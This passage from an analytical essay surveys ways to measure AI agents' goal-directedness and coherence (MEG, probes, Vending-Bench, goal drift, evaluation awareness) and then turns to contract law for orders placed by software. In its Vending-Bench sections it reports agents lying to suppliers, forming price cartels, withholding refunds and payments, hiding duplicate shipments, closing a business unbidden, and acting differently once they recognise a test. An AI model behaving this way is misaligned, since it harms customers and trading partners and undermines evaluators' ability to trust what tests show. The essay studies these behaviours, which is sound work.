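Standard benchmarks of tool use measure whether a model makes the correct tool calls, not whether those calls depend on its ends and means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys metrics that compare each call with a correct answer. In one benchmark, a response is correct if the model calls the right tools with the right inputs, or calls none when it needs none. An assistant with well-trained habits could score very well, just as the rats chose the correct lever for each signal. A developer could turn such a benchmark into a test of means-end rationality by adding the three altered versions of each task and scoring all four versions together.

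### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Computer scientists have proposed more general measures that don't depend on a particular tool or task. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on Dennett's idea that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. They compare two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it has just encountered to what it does next. An "agent" mostly picks whichever action best serves some goal. If *D* is the probability that the device hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and *G* is the probability that the agent hypotheses give to it, and neither kind is favoured at the start, then Bayes' rule gives

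P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the square in front of the triangle and its last move. The scores below are −ln *D* and −ln *G*, so the lower score in each row means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
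|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device (92%) |

The method still attributes the inefficient route to an agent, because reaching that balloon by accident would be hard. But it only tests which description predicts better, without examining what happens inside the system. For example, one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo reacts directly to the board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of that network than a list of its weights.

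MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, with *n* options, the prediction is

*p*_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × EU(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*d*′, *s*))

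where the sum covers all the options and EU is the expected utility of an option, given the goal. The number β sets how reliably the system picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of E[ln *p*_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Choosing the best-fitting β means that a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. Over several decisions, the terms add up.

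The paper's example is a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for an assistant that picks the right one of two seals 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the right seal a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction that gives each seal a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. An assistant that always picked the right seal would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum for twelve such choices is about 8.3, because a longer task can provide more evidence.

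MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero if the system can't affect the goal. They also found that the score for a known goal fell when they made the goal easier to reach. If nearly every seal in the catalogue fitted the pump, ordering one that fitted would be little evidence of what the assistant was pursuing.

An assistant that reliably picked the *wrong* seal would also score 0.69 on MEG, because its choices depend just as strongly on which seal is right. The paper mentions a version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. More seriously, any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the paper warns against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations observed,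 so a rat that presses the lever from habit would score highly for the goal of getting food if the food was never spoiled in those situations.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds the missing change into its definition of agents, which are roughly systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This extends the idea behind cutting the link between lever and food to any system that a causal model can describe. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the definition determines whether a system is an agent, but not to what degree. A tester also has to specify when the adaptation may happen. If the part finder broke and the developers retrained the assistant to avoid it, the assistant's behaviour would have adapted, but the developers might have done all the matching of means to ends. To judge the assistant itself, the tester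 should count only changes in behaviour within the session.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability depends on what the observer already knows and can compute. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further. It holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and doubts that observation can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score measures only how well some formal model fits a system.

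One argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description. Another example is a grid in which the mouse ends up in the same black hole whichever way it turns. Every choice is equally good there, so a mouse pursuing the black hole behaves no differently from one wandering at random. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which soon makes the calculations unmanageable.

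The black hole example shows why a tester needs situations where the choice makes a difference. Otherwise, a score of zero shows only a lack of evidence. Competition matters when an assistant haggles with a supplier's software, but a tester can remove it by replacing the supplier with a fixed script. The problem of fine description is harder to solve. To test whether the assistant wants seals that fit or just an order that looks right, the tester could add a seal whose name matches the pump but whose listed diameter doesn't. Each such test rules out some candidate ends and leaves others, though the capacity thesis doesn't require identifying the exact end.

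The general charge of observer-relativity seems to confuse the choice of test with its result. A tester chooses which end to examine and how large an interaction to require. But if the assistant's calls fall from 90% to 20% when the finder doesn't cover the pump, every observer who runs the same test will see that drop. The charge is stronger against a measure such as Orseau's, which changes with the observer's starting assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that goal-directedness measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in simulations under varying constraints, which the four-version test does on a small scale.

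### A language model in a maze

A system can also fail a behavioural test because it lacks skill. Tom Everitt and colleagues address this problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). According to Rajcic and Søgaard, their method estimates a model's relevant capabilities in controlled settings, works out the best the model could do with them, and compares this with what it does. Suppose a tester checks each skill separately and finds that the assistant reads part numbers correctly 95% of the time and fills in order forms correctly 95% of the time. If a purchase needs only these skills and the errors are independent, the assistant should succeed about 90% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it isn't using all of its ability for the task, or it lacks another skill needed to combine the steps. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation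 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and generalises across tasks.

Arghal and colleagues studied this question by examining a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, navigate grids written out as text. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

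The model chose a best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. This comparison is half of the four-version test, because it varies whether the means is needed but not the goal. The drop of 83 percentage points is good evidence that fetching the key depended on what the key would do. A full test would also include grids in which the model had no reason to reach the goal.

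The remaining 17% looks like interference from something the model had learned earlier. In the grids without a door, 75% of its poor moves went towards the useless key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress, as in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in its prompt.

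Researchers trained probes to examine the model's internal states. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as what is in a given square, from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were off by no more than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned in writing, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to predict.

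The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given the map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, those moves were coherent, like ordering the wrong seal after misreading the catalogue. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would fit a wrong map by chance. Such matches could be common, because on an open floor two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did.

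A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its prediction of one move couldn't inform its prediction of the next. After the model had reasoned, the best version got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got only 42% of first moves right but did better on longer sequences, predicting the first five moves correctly 7% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but an informed guesser would do better because routes tend to continue in the same direction for several squares. The results are reasonable evidence that the model's internal states contain a rough plan, but much weaker evidence that they contain a detailed one.

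Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments by replacing some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the numbers in every layer, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, didn't change the move. They describe the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open challenge. Their results come from one model in a simple, fully visible world, so they don't show what much stronger models do when they buy things.

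Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern. This is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on another. But Arghal's probes read the activity of a single model as it worked through particular grids, so this result isn't direct evidence against them.

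*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* is more open to the objection, because it trains classifiers to recognise goal-directedness across models. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, its examples of goal-directed models are those trained with sparse signals. The classifiers can be no better than the choice of which examples to label goal-directed.

### Planning or imitation?

An assistant that passes the four-version test might still only be imitating human writing, in which many buyers give up on a useless tool or drop an errand that no longer serves a purpose.

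Heyes and Dickinson faced the same problem with animals. Evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so their behaviour can look rational in natural situations even when no belief or desire is behind it. Their solution is to test animals in situations where an act no longer has its usual result. In one such experiment, a pigeon had learned that a visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died out, so food followed the signal again, and this made the pigeon resume pecking even though pecking prevented the food.

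A tester could give the assistant a similar problem in an invented shop, where a help page explains that the button marked "cancel" places the order and the button marked "buy" deletes it. An assistant that imitated ordinary purchases would press the wrong button. The example of the key in the maze suggests that this is a fair challenge, since a familiar association can influence a model even when nothing in the task supports it.

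A pass on a test like the shop with reversed buttons is much stronger evidence that an assistant fits means to ends than a pass on the ordinary test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system that fits means to ends would pass the ordinary test 95% of the time, and one that only repeats familiar patterns would pass it 80% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.2 times as likely from the first system as from the second. If the figures for the shop with reversed buttons are 80% and 10%, a pass is eight times as likely.

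The reversed buttons wouldn't rule out a more capable kind of imitation, in which the model might work out what a sensible buyer would do in a shop that no text has ever described. But to do this, it would have to keep track of what the buyer wants and which button would bring it about, which is already a way of fitting means to ends. "Imitation" would then describe what the model learned from, not how it chooses. Arghal and colleagues cite a case that makes this plausible. A model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. The case shows that imitation can produce a working model of a situation, but not that it produces an end, because predicting moves isn't the same as trying to win.

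Probes alone can't distinguish a model that is planning a purchase from one that is predicting how a fictional buyer's purchase will go. Both might contain the part number, the state of the finder and the next few steps, and a probe could read all of this in either model. It could also read facts that the model has taken in from the prompt but never uses.

Changing those internal states would be more informative. The tester could leave the text alone and alter whatever inside the assistant represents the finder as covering this pump. Suppose calls to the finder then fell sharply when the workshop wanted seals, but hardly changed when it didn't. The assistant's steps would then depend on its representations of ends and means, as means-end rationality requires. A machine that only looked up stored replies would have no such representation to alter. However, a model working out the choices of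 a buyer it was portraying could produce the same result. The experiment would therefore show that something in the system fits means to ends, but not whether the ends belong to the model or to the character.

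## Measuring coherence over long tasks and in deployment

A test of one decision, such as whether to call the part finder, takes minutes, but a purchasing assistant may work for the repair workshop for months. Suppose that on Monday it promises a supplier all of the month's orders for 8% off. On Wednesday it finds gasket sheet £5 cheaper elsewhere and buys it there, which cancels the discount. On Friday it sees that the supplier's prices have gone up and negotiates the same deal again. Each step is a sensible way to save money on that day's purchase, and the assistant could pass the four-version test on every one, yet it never receives the discount it keeps negotiating. The assistant that always ran one more search before ordering had a similar fault, which no single step revealed.

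To catch such faults, a tester has to record how a run unfolds as well as how it ends. At least four things are worth recording.

| What to record | Example from the assistant's log | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the goal stays the same | After three weeks it buys whatever is cheapest, whether or not it fits | The workshop changed its instructions |
| Contradictory actions | It cancels an order it placed the day before | A better offer arrived overnight |
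| Recovery from obstacles | It finds a new supplier when the old one closes | A member of staff told it to |
| Variation between runs | Ten copies with the same instructions spend very different amounts | The suppliers replied differently |

### A year with a vending machine

The best-known long test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a small business. Each language model started with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots and a fee of $2 a day. The model had to email wholesalers, order stock, set prices and instruct a second model, which stood in for a human worker, to fill the machine and collect the cash. The difficulty lay in doing all these jobs for simulated months, though each was easy by itself, while seeing only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record and any notes the model had saved. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one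 person did the same task for five hours.

| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but it ended its worst run with less than it started with. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it failed to restock the machine. It then announced that it was closing the business, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI. Much of this behavior was coherent given a false belief, like the order from the misread catalogue. But the model didn't recover from its mistake, although it could have checked the stock again the next day.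 It also abandoned its goal by deciding to close the business, which it had not been instructed to do.

Even the most profitable run had a smaller fault of this kind, in which the model repeatedly ordered new products when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in storage. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the breakdowns happened and when the model's context filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

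Those models are now old, and Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the bank balance at the end. On its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 over five runs, with a spread of $1,074 either way. These figures aren't comparable with those for the first version, which had different rules and shorter runs. But the best models now keep working throughout a run. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the 2025 models did less and less after about 120 days.

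Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the leading model's score. A model can pursue profit steadily all year and still negotiate badly, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a lack of coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, likewise notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Other evaluations therefore also record intermediate progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

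Scores also reflect both a model's coherence and its scruples. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how several models behaved alone and in an "arena" where they ran competing vending machines at one location.

| Model | Average balance when alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
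| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. A tester who counted contradictions would include this one between what the model knew and what it wrote, but the lie was an effective way to get a lower price. To separate lies from mistakes, Andon Labs sensibly counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

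Testers need to interpret broken promises with similar care. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 breaking agreements with rival agents. The model might have been inconsistent, or it might have planned to let the rivals raise their prices and then undercut them. To tell which, the tester would have to check whether the model intended to keep the agreements when it made them.

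### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Claude did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Returning to discounts undid a decision that Claude had made for the sake of profit, even though any one discount might have been a reasonable way to please a customer.

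IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that this first phase made no profit and that a second phase went better. The companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional AI roles together in the second phase, so it is unclear how much each change helped. Adding a supervising AI does not guarantee success. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices in which one AI agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined.

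In a much more recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (published in December 2026), three current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, with no human help and no unsolicited sales messages allowed. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. The five Fable businesses made eleven sales in total and lost about $203 each.

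An agent that did nothing would have topped this ranking, because every competitor lost money. Seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new business to find customers, and a sensible founder might well spend money in the first three days. The losses are therefore weak evidence of whether the models pursued profit coherently. A tester would need to know whether each business's advertising, prices and products fitted together, and whether the agent changed its plan when nobody bought anything.

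### When the goal drifts

Claude's return to discount codes may have been a lapse, or Claude may have been gradually giving more weight to pleasing customers and less to making a profit. Researchers call such a gradual change goal drift. A tester can look for it by repeatedly offering a choice between an option that serves the original goal and one that serves a rival goal. Suppose the workshop asks for parts that last, and suppliers then send two hundred messages about low prices. If the assistant picks the durable part 95% of the time before the messages and 70% afterwards, it has drifted by 25 percentage points.

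Arike, Donoway and colleagues used a similar design in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift tended to accompany a growing tendency to repeat patterns from the context as the context got longer, which suggests that some of the drift was closer to habit than to a change of mind. The Vending-Bench 2 runs, which are hundreds of times longer, give some reason to think that newer models may do better.

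Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat goal persistence as one of three dimensions of agency, along with stable preferences and the ability to proceed without constant supervision. They define persistence as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles and changing strategy when the first attempt fails. Changing strategy matters because an assistant that emails a supplier that has closed every morning for a month has kept its goal in some sense, but isn't adapting its means to that goal.

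Drift alone doesn't count against the capacity thesis. An assistant that came to care only about low prices, and then efficiently bought the cheapest parts, would still be fitting means to an end, though no longer the workshop's end. It would be stronger evidence against agency if the assistant's goal changed so often that none lasted long enough to explain a whole purchase.

### Consistent and varying error

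Repeated runs provide another way to tell a settled goal from noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely single runs scatter around the model's own average. The study's main measure, which it calls error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

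error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose the workshop wants twelve seals and runs three different assistants ten times each. Error here is the average squared difference from twelve.

| Seals ordered in ten runs | Average order | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 five times, 14 five times | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
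| 12 eight times, 7 twice | 11 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were still much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

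Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to stay on course over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

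That forecast seems too strong, partly because of how the ratio works. For a single pass-or-fail task with failure probability *p*, the squared error is *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*. A model that fails half the time scores 0.5, and one that fails a tenth of the time scores 0.9, so a more reliable model scores as *more* incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and a higher ratio. This arithmetic can't explain the difference in incoherence between long and short runs, which had similar accuracy. But it's unclear whether longer reasoning caused that difference, because a model may reason for longer after it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one model.

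A deeper problem is that error-incoherence depends on variation between runs, which isn't the same as means-end incoherence. If the assistant buys from a fast supplier in five runs and a cheap one in the other five, each purchase may be a good plan. And an assistant that orders against its own note in the same way every time would have an error-incoherence of zero. The researchers point out that the measure also needs a right answer to compare with, which many open-ended goals don't have. The vending-machine models give a practical reason for doubt too, because Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which is a consistent kind of misbehaviour.

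In the study, averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. An assistant could draft an order ten times and send the most common version, since it can't average orders after sending them.

### Time horizons

The evidence that AI systems can now carry out long tasks comes mostly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In a November 2026 report on the model abilities that matter for AI research, METR gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which largely involve software, horizons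 are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Success on long tasks is good evidence of coherence, because even a small chance of error at each step makes most of them fail. A model that completes a 1,000-step task half the time either makes a ruinous error at only about 0.07% of steps or notices and repairs its errors. Either way, its later steps have to fit its earlier ones. An assistant that kept undoing its own work would rarely finish, so P(*T* | not-*R*) should be much lower for a long and unfamiliar task than for a short one.

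But a time horizon doesn't measure coherence. It is stated in the hours a task takes a human, and a model may finish a day-long task quickly because it can already use a technique that a person would have to work out. Failure is just as ambiguous, since a model may pursue a goal without mistakes until it meets a problem it lacks the skill to solve. Boddy and Joseph object more generally that such benchmarks mix agency with intelligence. A less coherent model could also have a longer horizon than another, if its greater skill made up for more wasted steps.

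Checkable answers help too. When a program fails its tests, the model gets an error message that often shows where the problem is, but a purchasing assistant gets no such message when it forfeits a discount. This may partly explain why models with time horizons of many hours still fall short on other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A tester could turn a time-horizon task into a test of coherence by comparing the model's result with the one predicted from its separate skills, as Everitt and colleagues do, and then checking whether contradictory steps explain any shortfall.

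### Systems that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Current models often detect tests, and this can affect what they do. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's safety tests, the model showed more signs of being aware of evaluation than its predecessor. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses comparable figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

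*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial situation, but the 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

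Awareness of being tested can also make a model do worse. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Caution is a reasonable response to the belief that one's trading partners may be fake, and the belief was partly right, because the suppliers were designed to cheat. The bank balance alone therefore may not show that the model pursued profit poorly.

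In a talk hosted by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a case where the same belief made a model less scrupulous. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. The choice may have been coherent, since withholding money from customers who don't exist harms nobody, but it is a poor guide to how the model would treat real customers, at least if it could tell the difference.

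A tester can also vary whether the model believes it is being tested. For the purchasing assistant, that means running the four-version test twice, once with a line stating that the purchase is a test and once without. If a working part finder raises the rate of calls by about the same amount in both sets, awareness of the test probably isn't producing the result. The check is imperfect because a model may recognise the test without the line, and then both sets measure how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.

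Records from real use avoid much of this problem, but they have the same difficulties as Project Vend, where staff intervened, circumstances changed and nobody could run the same month twice. A compromise is to save the assistant's complete state partway through a real purchase, including its notes and messages, and run ten copies from that point with the payment system disconnected. The copies would start from a real situation, and the tester could compare their choices with what the original assistant went on to buy.

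## How present law assigns AI outputs and liability

Even if tests gave the workshop good evidence that its purchasing assistant fits means to ends, that evidence would do little to settle the dispute over the wrong seals. A judge would need to know whether the order was binding. Other disputes might depend on whose statement an email was, who owns a report the assistant wrote, or who pays when someone gets hurt. Courts and legislators answer these questions almost entirely by looking at the people and companies around the software.

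### Whether the order binds the workshop

A contract normally needs two parties who agree, but nobody at the workshop was thinking about part numbers when the assistant placed its order. Courts dealt with a simpler form of this problem before language models existed. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies a computer system had issued on terms the insurers had set in advance, even if they didn't yet know about a particular policy.

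In the United States, the rule comes from legislation based on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same wording.

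The official comments trace the missing human intention to an earlier point, saying that it "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes what the person's electronic agent does. In one example, close to the workshop's case, a company programs its computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level, and the resulting purchase order is the company's. The comments add that the section keeps anyone from ascribing the order to the machine.

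The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with no volition of its own, but thought that such agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They didn't explain what difference this would make. The most natural reading is that the Act would still cover more capable systems, so their users would remain bound.

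The Act also has rules about errors, and they divide the possible explanations of the wrong order differently from a test of coherence.

| What went wrong | Was the assistant coherent? | How an American court would treat the order under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the catalogue | Yes | Under the ordinary law of mistake |
| The supplier's web form dropped a digit | Yes | As a change in transmission, with a special rule if the parties had agreed on a checking procedure |
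| The assistant ordered against its own note | No | Under the ordinary law of mistake |

The special rule protects a party that used the agreed check if the other party did not use it and would have caught the change by doing so. If the workshop had used the check and the supplier hadn't, the workshop could cancel. The Act does not distinguish the first case from the third, although only the third involves means-end incoherence.

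The Act gives more protection against a person's errors than against software's. If the foreman types the wrong part number into the supplier's automated shop and gets no chance to correct it, the foreman can escape the order by telling the supplier promptly and returning the seals as instructed, provided the foreman hasn't benefited from them. This rule covers only errors by individuals, so it doesn't apply if the assistant makes the same error. The workshop would then have to rely on the law of mistake, under which it usually matters whether the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the order was wrong.

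### What a trading program knew

That is hard to apply if the supplier's side is automated too. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew about a deal that its software had made on its own.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software designed almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it would keep running even if there were too few orders. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. With few orders left, the exchange's systems automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times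 the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake by the two customers. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, so the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time of programming until the contracts formed. The judges asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that they concluded he lacked the required knowledge. Quoine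 therefore had no right to cancel the trades. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them.

The majority stated its rule for deterministic software, which it described as always giving the same output for the same input and as doing just what its programmer set it to do. B2C2's program fits both descriptions, but a language model under greedy selection fits only the first. The assistant would write the same wrong part number every time, yet no programmer chose that number or wrote any rule about seals. Examining the mind of whoever trained the model would reveal nothing about this order.

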